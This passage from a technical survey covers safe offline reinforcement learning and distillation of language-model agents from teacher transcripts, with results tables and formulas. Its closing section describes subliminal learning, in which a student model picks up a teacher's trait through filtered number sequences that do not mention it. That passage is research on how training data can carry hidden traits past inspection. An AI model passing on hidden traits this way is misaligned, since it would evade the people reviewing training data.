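Adding a cost label was not enough. But the last figure overstates the importance of random actions, because most of it comes from one task, Car-Run. On the other four tasks, the deterministic version's relative cost averages 1.30.

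CDT was less reliable on the full benchmark. It usually earned more reward than the policy cloned from safe data, but it met the limit on only 21 of the 38 tasks, while the cloned policy met it on 31.

*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) treats return and cost too similarly, because a return target is a value to aim for while a cost limit is a maximum. Conditioning on a cost equal to the limit makes the policy imitate trajectories that came close to breaking it, and the data may contain few of these.

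Their method, B2R, keeps only the trajectories within the limit and shifts their cost labels so that each one starts at κ:

$$\hat C'_t=\hat C_t+\kappa-C(\tau)$$

Ĉₜ is the original cost-to-go. If the limit is 10 and a trajectory's total cost is 4, its labels now run from 10 down to 6 instead of from 4 to 0. The student can therefore use every safe trajectory to learn how to act when the operator asks for a cost of 10.

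The shift also changes the label's meaning from the cost still to come, which is unknown while the policy is running, to the remaining budget. The remaining budget is always known, because it is the limit minus the cost so far. B2R met the limit on 35 of the 38 tasks, but it also filters the data and conditions on return, so this result does not show how much the shifted labels contributed.

### Learning from trajectories to avoid

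Unsafe trajectories can also serve as examples of what not to do. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) proposes TraC, a method that sorts the data into desirable and undesirable sets. The desirable set contains the safe trajectories with the highest returns, such as the top half. The undesirable set contains all the unsafe trajectories and sometimes the safe ones with the lowest returns.

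An obvious approach would be to raise the log-probability of the desirable actions and lower that of the undesirable ones. But a log-probability has no lower bound, so training could keep improving its score by making bad actions ever less likely, without learning anything more about good ones. TraC instead compares the student with a reference policy, which is a clone of all the data. It gives each trajectory a score ψ and converts this into a probability that the trajectory is desirable:

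$$\psi(\tau)=\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad P(\text{desirable}\mid\tau)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\psi(\tau)}}$$

Suppose the student is twice as likely as the reference policy to take each of ten recorded actions. With α = 0.2 and no discounting, the score is 10 × 0.2 × ln 2 ≈ 1.39, and the probability is 80%. Training adjusts the student to match these probabilities to the labels. Once an undesirable trajectory is unlikely enough under the student, making it even less likely brings almost no gain.

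An unsafe trajectory usually contains many harmless actions, and TraC lowers the score of the whole trajectory. But harmless actions also appear in the desirable set, where training makes them more likely. The two effects partly cancel, so training should mainly change the likelihood of the actions that distinguish the sets.

The table compares TraC with the earlier methods on all 38 tasks. Each cell gives the average return followed by the relative cost. The last column shows the number of tasks on which a method met the limit.

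| Method | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive | Tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of all data | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.42, 2.06 | 7 |
| Clone of safe data | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 | 31 |
| CDT | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 | 21 |
| TraC | 0.40, 0.92 | 0.61, 0.52 | 0.53, 0.55 | 34 |

TraC had a relative cost of 0.64 on the hard roads with sparse traffic, where the clone of safe data had failed. Gong and colleagues report a relative cost of 3.25 for the clone, with a spread of only 0.1, so a single unlucky training run probably did not cause the failure. They also point out that CDT's average return in MetaDrive depends heavily on two tasks where CDT broke the limit. Without those tasks, its average falls from 0.42 to 0.29.

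The reference policy was essential. When Gong and colleagues did not train it, the average return in BulletSafetyGym fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and the relative cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71. They also used different settings for each simulator, including the share of safe trajectories that counted as desirable. These settings would be hard to choose without running the policy.

TraC needs to know the return and cost of every trajectory. It can be easier to collect a few examples of bad behaviour, such as cars running red lights, than to write a cost function. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) starts with a small set of such examples and a large set of trajectories that range from safe to unsafe. Both sets have high returns, and neither has reward or cost labels.

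OSIL first trains a model to give each state and action a cost between 0 and 1, so that the total for a bad trajectory tends to exceed the total for a mixed one. Some mixed trajectories are just as dangerous, but the comparison is right often enough to be useful. A second network, Q with subscript c, estimates the total future cost of an action. The student then minimises

$$-\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{s_0}\left[Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))\right]$$

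The first term is ordinary behaviour cloning on the mixed data 𝒟. The second penalises actions for which the model predicts a high cost. The weight α rises when the student's actions look more dangerous than the recorded ones.

On six DSRL tasks, a plain clone of the mixed data earned high returns but also had a high safety cost. OSIL kept the returns high and brought the cost close to that of a CDT policy trained with the true reward and cost labels. In a navigation task, OSIL's performance gradually declined as Burnwal and colleagues reduced the number of bad examples from 50 to 5. The smaller sets covered fewer kinds of danger, and the cost model has no direct evidence about dangers missing from the examples.

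*DexDICE* (2026) instead uses ten safe trajectories and ten with high returns as good examples, along with the full unlabelled dataset. It met the safety limit on 31 of 38 tasks in a revised version of DSRL, while plain cloning often exceeded it. It used the true rewards and costs only to pick the examples.

### Generating safer data

If the data contain very few safe trajectories, selecting or reweighting them may leave too little to learn from. *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) generates the missing data with a diffusion model conditioned on a target cost and return. The diffusion model produces short sequences of states, an inverse dynamics model fills in the actions, and two other networks predict the rewards and costs.

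Yao and colleagues trained a policy on the result with BCQ-Lag, an offline reinforcement-learning method, instead of cloning it. BCQ-Lag selects actions with high estimated value from those that resemble the data, and it increases a penalty on cost while the estimated cost is above the limit.

The OASIS experiments used six BulletSafetyGym tasks with a cost limit of 20. Their datasets had many high-return, high-cost trajectories and few safe ones. The table gives averages over the six tasks.

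| Training method | Return | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the original data | 0.71 | 2.71 |
| BCQ-Lag on the original data | 0.78 | 3.21 |
| BCQ-Lag on data from a simpler generator | 0.41 | 1.78 |
| OASIS (BCQ-Lag on data from the diffusion model) | 0.55 | 0.53 |

OASIS met the limit on all six tasks. BCQ-Lag, trained on the original data, did not meet it on any despite its explicit cost penalty, probably because it also has to stay close to data that are mostly unsafe. Meeting the limit sometimes meant a much lower return. On Drone-Run, OASIS had a return of 0.13, compared with 0.62 for the plain clone. The comparison did not include a clone of the generated data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement needed reinforcement learning.

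The generated costs are predictions, like the returns of stitched trajectories, so a trajectory can look safe and still teach a dangerous action. Yao and colleagues prove a bound on how far the student's discounted cost can exceed the limit:

$$\frac{2C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(e_{\text{states}}+\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon_{\text{inv}}}{2}}+\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon_{\text{reg}}}{2}}\right)$$

C_max is the highest cost of one step, e_states collects the errors in the generated states, ε_inv measures the error in the inferred actions, and ε_reg is a KL divergence that measures how far the student departs from the generated data. With γ = 0.99 and C_max = 1, the factor in front is 200. Even with perfect generated data, ε_reg would have to be at most 0.00125 to guarantee an excess of at most 5. The bound shows where the errors come from but is too loose to certify a policy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge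 that it is still hard to avoid all violations when the original data are poor.

### Average cost and the cost of one episode

All these tests limit the average cost. A policy with a cost of 0 in 95% of episodes and 100 in the other 5% has an average cost of 5, well within a limit of 10. That may be acceptable if the cost represents wear on a motor, but not if it represents a collision.

Other constraints address bad episodes more directly, by limiting either the probability that an episode's cost exceeds κ or the average cost of the worst episodes. Burnwal and colleagues report the average cost over the worst 20% of runs, which would be 25 for the policy in this example.

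The strictest requirement is that no step violates the constraint. Keswani and colleagues call a state *feasible* if some policy starting there could avoid every later violation. A car ten metres from a wall and moving too fast to stop or turn is in an infeasible state, even though it has not hit anything. FOCAL trains its policy to seek reward in states it estimates to be feasible and to reduce danger in the others. Its published results still use DSRL's average cost, so they do not show that the policy was safe at every step.

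Filtering every recorded trajectory for harm doesn't guarantee that the cloned policy will be safe in every episode. If a manoeuvre causes harm in 5% of runs, the filter keeps the other 95%, and the policy can still learn the manoeuvre from them.

Suppose half of the recorded drives include an overtaking manoeuvre that causes a crash 5% of the time, and the other half are harmless. After the filter removes the drives that crash, 48.7% of the remaining drives still include overtaking. A perfect clone of the filtered data therefore crashes in 2.4% of episodes, barely below the 2.5% in the original data, and collecting more drives doesn't lower that rate.

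Selecting safe drives for return as well can make the student more dangerous. If overtaking saves time, the best half of the safe drives consists almost entirely of successful overtaking, and a policy cloned from that half crashes in 4.9% of episodes. As with the winning gambles, this selects for luck, but here the bad outcomes are rare and easier to miss. CDT's relabelling could favour such drives too, since it imitates the best recorded trajectory within the cost limit. Liu and colleagues reduce the risk by removing isolated outliers and sampling from several trajectories near the best one, but neither step would remove a manoeuvre that usually succeeds. TraC has an advantage here because its undesirable set includes the crashes, all of which involve overtaking.

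Repeating the manoeuvre in a simulator can expose the risk, but if the true crash rate is 5%, it takes 59 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. Testing the finished policy takes a similar number of episodes. DSRL's standard evaluation runs 20 episodes per trained policy, and a policy that crashes in 5% of episodes has a 36% chance of completing all 20 without a crash. Showing with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below 1% takes about 300 consecutive episodes without a crash.

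Engineers can also check actions while the policy is running. FOCAL generates several candidate actions at each step, discards those it estimates to be unsafe, and takes the one with the highest estimated reward among the rest. If none passes, it takes the least dangerous. Keswani and colleagues note that this reduces violations but cannot eliminate them, because the candidates may not include a safe action and the danger estimate can be wrong. The policy can also stop in unfamiliar states, but only where stopping is safe.

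## Language model agents trained on other models' transcripts

A language model agent works in turns. In each turn the model writes some reasoning and a command, a program runs the command, and the result becomes part of the model's input for the next turn. Engineers call that program the *harness*, a term the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* defines (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). An agent that repairs software might search the code, open a file, edit it and run the tests. Developers often use behaviour cloning to train a cheaper model, saving a strong agent's transcripts and training the cheaper model to reproduce the agent's reasoning and commands.

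### Transcripts as trajectories

In the notation of *USA* (2026), a paper on training such agents, a transcript is

$$\zeta=(x,\,y_1,\,o_1,\,\dots,\,y_K,\,o_K,\,y_{K+1})$$

Here x is the task, each y is text from the model, and each o is an observation, such as the output of a command. The model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the action is the next token and the state is all the text before it. Training uses the usual cloning objective for discrete actions, but sums the log-probabilities of only the tokens the teacher wrote. The observations stay in the input but don't count towards the loss, because the environment will supply them when the student works alone.

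Practitioners call behaviour cloning on another model's transcripts *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), because the student is a language model that has already had other training. The loss is the same whether each token or each whole tool call counts as an action, because the log-probabilities of the tokens in a tool call add up to the log-probability of the call. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives the SFT loss from one that compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible next token, by replacing the teacher's full list of probabilities with the one token the teacher wrote.

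An agent's state includes its own earlier text. If the student's third turn wrongly places a bug in a certain file, that error is still in its input 20 turns later, even if the student has not changed any code.

### The usual recipe

Developers run the teacher on thousands of tasks, check each result automatically, and fine-tune the student on the transcripts that pass. They call this filtered cloning *rejection sampling*. The check may use software tests, the known answer to a mathematics problem, or a success signal from a simulated website.

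In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) found that filtering helped an 8-billion-parameter SFT student recover 6.5 to 7 percentage points more of its teachers' improvement. How the teacher samples its text also matters. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), teachers sometimes produced degenerate text near the end of long transcripts, so the researchers made the sampling less random.

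### Drift in software tasks

Language model researchers often call the mismatch between training transcripts and the student's own runs *exposure bias*. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured it for software agents in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. The teacher was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the two students, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, had already learned from its transcripts.

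Each model attempted the same ten problems 50 times. After every turn, a separate model converted the transcript so far into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that similar texts had similar numbers. Lauffer and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped distribution to groups of these lists, with mean m and covariance Σ, and compared student with teacher using the Fréchet distance, whose square is

$$\lVert m_S-m_T\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_T-2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_T)^{1/2}\right)$$

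The distance between the students' and the teacher's transcripts dipped slightly over the first ten turns, rose sharply until about turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. The distance was similar for both students. Different groups of the teacher's transcripts stayed close to each other, so the natural spread of transcripts over time does not fully explain the increase.

The measurement shows that the texts diverge, but not how much the divergence harms the result. A student that fixes the bug in a different but equally good way also diverges from the teacher's transcripts. The estimates are also rough, because each group had only ten transcripts for fitting a 4,096-dimensional distribution.

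### Letting the teacher take over

DAgger has the teacher suggest the next action at every state the student reaches. Lauffer, describing *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, identifies two drawbacks of this approach for language models. Software tests need a finished repair, so they can't check a single suggested action. The teacher also has to reprocess the long transcript at every turn.

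Lauffer and colleagues instead let the student begin each task. The teacher took over at a random point within the first 30 turns and worked until the end. At the handover, the harness rewrote the transcript in the teacher's usual format, without indicating that another model had produced the earlier turns. In one example, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the teacher then found it, wrote a repair and tested it.

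The researchers kept only the runs whose repairs passed the tests and trained the student only on the teacher's turns. The student's turns remained in the input, so it learned to continue from its own situations without learning to repeat its mistakes. The table shows the share of bugs that the 32-billion-parameter student fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects.

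| Added training data | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full teacher transcripts | 36.0% |
| 961 takeover and 961 full teacher transcripts | 39.0% |
| 961 takeover and 2,000 full teacher transcripts | 40.0% |

Including takeovers raised the result from 36% to 40%, with nearly 3,000 transcripts in both cases. Lauffer and colleagues report relative gains over full teacher transcripts of 13% for this student and 14% for the smaller one. With 500 problems, the 36% and 40% results each have a standard error of about two points, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the similar gains for both students make it more credible.

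Also training on the student's turns cut the larger student's score from 40% to 31.8%, removing almost all the benefit, but made no difference to the smaller student. Lauffer and colleagues also tested when to hand over. Scores were 31% for takeovers in turns 0–6, 32.4% for turns 7–15 and 32.6% for turns 16–30. They conclude that later takeovers help more, but the highest and lowest scores differ by only eight problems.

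Some runs that passed the tests were still poor examples because they solved an easy problem while reading files over and over. The researchers removed any run with three identical actions in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. These runs made up only 3.6% of the larger student's data, but leaving them in lowered its score to 36.4%. They made up 8.5% of the smaller student's data, and leaving them in lowered its score on a different set of problems from 17% to 11%, below the 13.3% it achieved without the added data.

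### On-policy distillation

*On-policy distillation* also starts from the student's runs, but the teacher doesn't have to write anything. The teacher only calculates the probability it would have given each token in the finished transcript. Training then brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. This gives the student a target at every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives it a single reward at the end.

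Two versions of the KL divergence can measure the difference between the models. For a state s, the forward version, which Rusu and colleagues used for Atari policies, and the reverse version are

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\Vert\pi_\theta)=\sum_a\pi_T(a\mid s)\ln\frac{\pi_T(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)},\qquad
\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\Vert\pi_T)=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_T(a\mid s)}$$

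Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices, so it heavily penalises a student that gives one of them very low probability, while reverse KL averages over the student's own choices and heavily penalises those the teacher would rarely make.

Suppose the teacher uses two good commands with probability 0.495 each and a harmful one with probability 0.01. The first student uses all three equally often. The second uses one good command 98% of the time and each of the other two commands 1% of the time. Forward KL is 0.36 for the first student and 1.59 for the second, so minimising it selects the first, which runs the harmful command a third of the time. Reverse KL is 0.91 for the first and 0.63 for the second, so minimising it selects the second. A student able to match the teacher exactly would bring both divergences to zero.

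Most on-policy distillation uses reverse KL, which is easy to estimate from the student's own tokens. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the token contributes ln 50, or about 3.9, to the loss. But the direction of the KL and the source of the transcripts are separate choices. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that a student can also learn from a teacher's full probabilities on fixed, teacher-written transcripts.

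In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues combined these ideas for language models in Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD). By 2026, developers were using on-policy distillation to build some of the largest models. They take one *checkpoint*, a saved version of a model's parameters, and use reinforcement learning to train several specialists from it, for example in mathematics and tool use. They then train a single student from the same checkpoint, with the specialist for each task as its teacher. Xie and colleagues list GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models trained this way. Step 3.5 Flash and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 were instead trained with SFT on the specialists' transcripts.

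### Plain fine-tuning with separate tuning

Xie and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested whether on-policy distillation is worth the extra resources it requires. They used four starting models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and two groups of specialists. The mixed group covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries. The agent group covered database queries, household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and shopping on a simulated website. They measured the results on eleven benchmarks.

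The researchers tuned each method separately, especially its *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The best rate for SFT was often several times the best rate for on-policy distillation, and changing the rate alone shifted SFT's validation score by up to 11.3 points. Comparing the methods at a single rate can therefore make either one look worse than it is.

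The table shows how much of the specialists' improvement each student recovered. If training a specialist on a benchmark raises the score from 40 to 60, a student that scores 59 has recovered 95% of the improvement.

| Starting model | Mixed group, SFT | Mixed group, on-policy | Agent group, SFT | Agent group, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 94.7% | 96.9% | 98.3% | 96.8% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 95.5% | 97.0% | 95.1% | 97.9% |
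| Qwen3.5-4B | 98.6% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.2% | 97.9% | 99.0% | 99.3% |

SFT and on-policy distillation each did better in four of the eight comparisons, with averages of 97.0% and 97.4% respectively. Two other methods gave similar results. One trained the student on the teacher's full probabilities in the teacher's own transcripts. The other had the student write each response after a history from the teacher's transcript. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) also distinguishes who produced the earlier turns from who produced the current action, since either can come from the student or the teacher.

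For the largest model, a full on-policy training run took 383 GPU-hours for the mixed group and 416 for the agent group. SFT took 26 and 18, so on-policy training used 14.8 and 23.1 times as much compute. Most of the on-policy time went on generating the student's trajectories, which have to be new throughout training.

The ratios exclude the compute used to generate the teachers' transcripts, which was about 14 GPU-hours for the mixed group and 45 for the agent group. Adding all of it to the total for a single SFT run reduces the ratios to about 10 and 7. Developers can reuse the same transcripts while they tune SFT, but every on-policy run has to generate new ones.

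On-policy distillation did somewhat less damage than SFT to skills outside the specialists' areas. Averaged over the eight comparisons, benchmark scores for those skills fell by 2.5 points with on-policy distillation and 3.6 with SFT. With the 8-billion-parameter model and the agent group, they rose by 0.6 points with on-policy distillation and fell by 2.0 with SFT.

The shared checkpoint made the problem unusually easy, because each teacher had the same architecture as the student and differed from it only by further training. Even combining the specialists' parameter changes arithmetically, without distillation, recovered 99% of the improvement for the largest model and 87% for the smallest. Matching results under these conditions don't show that SFT will work as well when the teacher is a different and much larger model.

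### Why drift can stay harmless

Xie and colleagues explain their result with a bound on the difference between the student's and teacher's success rates. Like Foster and colleagues' analysis, it compares whole trajectories. For a given history and command, the environment responds in the same way to either model, so the KL divergence between whole transcripts is the sum L of the divergences at the model-written tokens, whose positions are 𝒯(ζ):

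$$L=\mathbb E_{\zeta\sim\text{teacher}}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T(\zeta)}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big),\qquad
\left|\text{success}_T-\text{success}_\theta\right|\le\sqrt{L/2}$$

If L is 0.02, the success rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. Although L is computed only from the teacher's transcripts, the bound applies to the student's own runs and has no additional factor for task length. Filtering changes the target to the distribution of the teacher's successful transcripts, but the same calculation applies.

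The bound is informative only when the average divergence per token is very small. In a transcript with 5,000 model-written tokens, L = 0.02 allows an average of only 0.000004 per token. An average of 0.001 gives L = 5, and the bound then exceeds 100%. Xie and colleagues did not measure how far their students drifted, so the bound explains how drift could have done little harm but does not show that the students drifted little.

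Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) reported further support for plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* They trained teachers by reinforcement learning on three sets of mathematics and number problems, then trained students from each teacher's original checkpoint. Students trained with SFT matched their teacher's accuracy in every case, and on-policy distillation did not improve accuracy or learning speed.

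### Agents that benefited from their own runs

Other 2026 studies report gains from training on the student's runs, often with more help from the teacher than plain on-policy distillation provides. In *DASH-OPD*, Xia, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to imitate a 30-billion-parameter model. On ScienceWorld, where agents carry out experiments in a simulated laboratory, plain on-policy distillation raised the 4-billion-parameter student's success rate only from 16.2% to 16.4%.

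The paper's own method, DASH-OPD, raised the student's result to 22.4%, close to the teacher's 23.0%. During training, control passes between the student and the teacher. The teacher takes over when it assigns the student's actions much lower probability than usual for several turns, and the student resumes control when it again assigns high probability to the teacher's actions. The teacher also takes over if the student repeats an action or sees the same observation three turns in a row.

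On ALFWorld, the 4-billion-parameter student's success rate rose from 33.9% to 36.5% with plain on-policy distillation and to 41.2% with DASH-OPD. The teacher solved only 40.9% of the tasks. The main comparison did not include SFT, so it doesn't show whether training on filtered teacher transcripts would have worked as well. The results come from one training seed and one attempt at each test task.

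Another problem for web agents is that their strongest teachers are usually commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities. In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) propose WebKD, which needs only the teacher's text. They first train the student on successful teacher transcripts and let it attempt the training tasks. For each failed attempt, the teacher finds the first serious mistake and rewrites the student's reasoning, notes and actions from there to the end. The web pages stay as the student saw them, so each correction applies to a situation the student reached.

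Web pages are too long to keep in full, so the harness keeps only the latest page and everything the student has written. The student therefore relies on its notes for information from earlier pages. If it wrote down the wrong order number, correcting its next click would leave the wrong number in its notes, where it could cause another mistake.

The teacher's writing style also made learning harder. Ishmam and Marino found that the student assigned far lower probability to the teacher's corrections than to its own text. Most of the training loss came from the reasoning in those corrections, and only a few percent came from the corrected actions. Ordinary SFT would therefore have mostly trained the student to match the teacher's wording. WebKD shows the teacher samples of the student's writing and prompts it to write corrections in that style, then gives more weight to reasoning that makes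 the corrected action more likely.

On TimeWarp, a benchmark that presents web tasks in page designs from different eras, WebKD's students scored about 5.5 to 10.7 points higher than students trained with plain cloning, reinforcement learning or other forms of teacher editing. WebKD uses situations the students visited and also corrects the notes and style, so the gain can't be attributed to avoiding distribution shift alone.

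### Why the studies disagree

Weak SFT baselines account for part of the disagreement. Xie and colleagues repeated four published comparisons of SFT and on-policy distillation, tuning both methods and filtering the teacher transcripts used for SFT. The table shows on-policy distillation's lead over SFT in percentage points.

| Study and task | Published lead | Lead after tuning and filtering |
|---|---|---|
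| Open-MOPD, mathematics, code and instructions | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD, school mathematics | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| TCOD, ALFWorld | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| ReOPD, mathematics with a code tool | 6.0 | 0.1 |

On-policy distillation stayed ahead in all four studies, but by much less. In TCOD, SFT's score rose from the published 28.8% to 65.7% before any tuning. This may be because Xie and colleagues trained on every action in an episode, while the software's default is to train only on the agent's last message. In the published SKD code, SFT trained the model to predict the questions as well as the answers. For three of the studies, Xie and colleagues chose settings using the same benchmarks on which they reported results, so the remaining leads are approximate.

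This criticism applies less to the software experiment. Lauffer and colleagues trained on both kinds of transcript with SFT and filtered both the same way, so the main difference was which model wrote the earlier turns.

Zhang and colleagues argue that on-policy distillation helps when the student can't represent the teacher's policy, even in single-decision tasks, where errors can't compound. Suppose a strong teacher solves 99% of its problems with a shortcut that a small student can't follow, and the other 1% with a longer method that the student could learn. Only one in 100 of the teacher's transcripts is then useful for SFT. With on-policy distillation, the student can try the longer method itself, and the teacher can rate a good attempt highly even if it would rarely have written it.

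Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of transcripts supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs can grow in proportion to the rarity of such examples. On-policy distillation can avoid this growth if the teacher assigns higher probabilities to the correct answers among the responses the student can give, but strong teachers don't always do so. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter student with two teachers of equal size. Its average score on competition mathematics rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with one teacher and to 27.1% with the other.

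Xie and colleagues' test with larger teachers seems to support the opposite conclusion. They kept the student at 1.7 billion parameters and compared specialist teachers of the same size with specialist teachers of 8 billion. Changes in other skills are given in benchmark points.

| Method and teacher size | Mixed group, recovered | Mixed group, other skills | Agent group, recovered | Agent group, other skills |
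|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 1.7B | 94.7% | −6.3 | 98.3% | −5.4 |
| SFT, 8B | 92.5% | −9.2 | 99.3% | −14.8 |
| On-policy, 1.7B | 96.9% | −6.1 | 96.8% | −2.1 |
| On-policy, 8B | 77.4% | −2.3 | 73.3% | −3.3 |

With the larger teachers, students trained with SFT learned the target tasks much better than those trained with on-policy distillation, but lost far more of their other skills. The better method depends on whether the student will do only the target tasks. A benchmark limited to those tasks would not measure the main advantage of on-policy distillation here.

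The student's low starting ability may explain why on-policy distillation recovered so little. In Xia and colleagues' tests, the same 1.7-billion-parameter model solved only 1.5% of ALFWorld tasks before distillation. If a student rarely gets past the first steps, the teacher can rarely guide the later steps, while teacher transcripts show the whole task. Xie and colleagues started every method from the base checkpoint. Ishmam and Marino instead fine-tuned their student on successful transcripts before using its own runs, and Lauffer and colleagues also chose students that were already fairly capable.

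Poor student runs also weaken the teacher's guidance, because the teacher has to continue from text unlike its own. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the teacher's chance of completing an answer correctly fell rapidly towards the student's as the student's part of the answer grew longer. Training on only the first 30% of each student response worked about as well as training on all of it, while training on the last 30% taught the student very little.

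In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this problem reversed exposure bias. Their method lets the student continue through small deviations. After a large one, the method returns to a point before the reasoning went wrong and has the teacher write a correction from there. The student's mistaken steps stay in the training example, followed by the correction, so that the student learns to recover. The method improved results on reasoning tasks by about 3% on average.

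Task length could matter too. Software agents can take up to 80 turns, and Lauffer and colleagues saw the sharpest divergence between turns 10 and 30. In Xia and colleagues' tests, ALFWorld agents had at most 30 turns, and shopping tasks usually took fewer than ten. Xie and colleagues tested agents on these shorter kinds of task and did not compare separately tuned methods on long software repairs, where teacher takeover had helped.

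## What a student model takes from its teacher beyond the task

Behaviour cloning trains a language model to predict every token its teacher wrote, so the student learns the teacher's tone and habits along with its way of doing the task. Style is often easier to copy than ability. A student can also acquire traits that nobody could find by reading the training text.

### Style and ability

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open language models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of publicly available ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers who didn't know which model had written which answer rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

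The results were different on tests of factual knowledge. The table shows the share of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of questions about facts in Wikipedia. ChatGPT answered 31% correctly.

| Student | Before cloning | After general ChatGPT conversations | After 6,000 similar questions answered by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| 13 billion parameters | 20% | 15% | 27% |

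Training on the general conversations made both students worse at factual questions but made their answers look more like ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained student 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, which made errors easy for non-experts to miss.

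The 6,000 targeted questions cover only a tiny part of Wikipedia, so training on them probably taught the students to use facts they had already learned. Gudibande and colleagues likewise argue that fine-tuning mostly draws out knowledge from earlier training. If the teacher has learned a fact that the student hasn't, cloning can teach the student to guess confidently, much as the robot in the earlier example learned to reach for a bolt it could not see. One benefit of copying style was that the students learned to decline some requests, as ChatGPT does, and their output became less toxic.

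Unlike the models of 2023, teachers now write out long reasoning before they answer, which gives the student intermediate steps to copy. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) describes training on such reasoning as the main way to distil reasoning into small models. Ability can transfer well under favourable conditions, as it did when the teachers and students in Xie and colleagues' work shared a checkpoint.

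### Small students and strong teachers

Small models can learn less from a teacher whose reasoning is long and elaborate than from one whose reasoning is simpler. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared two teachers of about 32 billion parameters, one that wrote long, reflective reasoning and one that wrote short solutions. They also compared a teacher of 72 billion parameters with one of 3 billion. The table gives the average scores of the six Qwen2.5 students on five mathematics tests.

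| Student size | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Short reasoning worked better for students of up to 3 billion parameters, and long reasoning for larger ones. The evidence that small students need small teachers is weaker. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves the average by about 0.7 points, which is nearly the whole difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter student.

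A small model already specialised in mathematics lost less from training on long reasoning than a general model of the same size, so size is not the only factor. The tokens whose probabilities changed most in training were words such as "wait" and "but", which suggests that students learned the style of long reasoning more readily than its substance.

The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 when trained on one part long reasoning to four parts short, better than with either kind alone. But *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* cites another 2025 study in which even a small amount of long-reasoning data sharply reduced small students' performance, so the right mixture probably depends on the model and the task.

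### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that have nothing to do with it. They called this *subliminal learning*. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the basic experiment:

1. They gave a model a standing instruction, or *system prompt*, to love a certain animal, such as cats. This was the teacher.
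2. They had the teacher continue lists of numbers.
3. They removed any reply that referred to the trait.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
5. They asked this student 50 questions such as what its favourite animal was.

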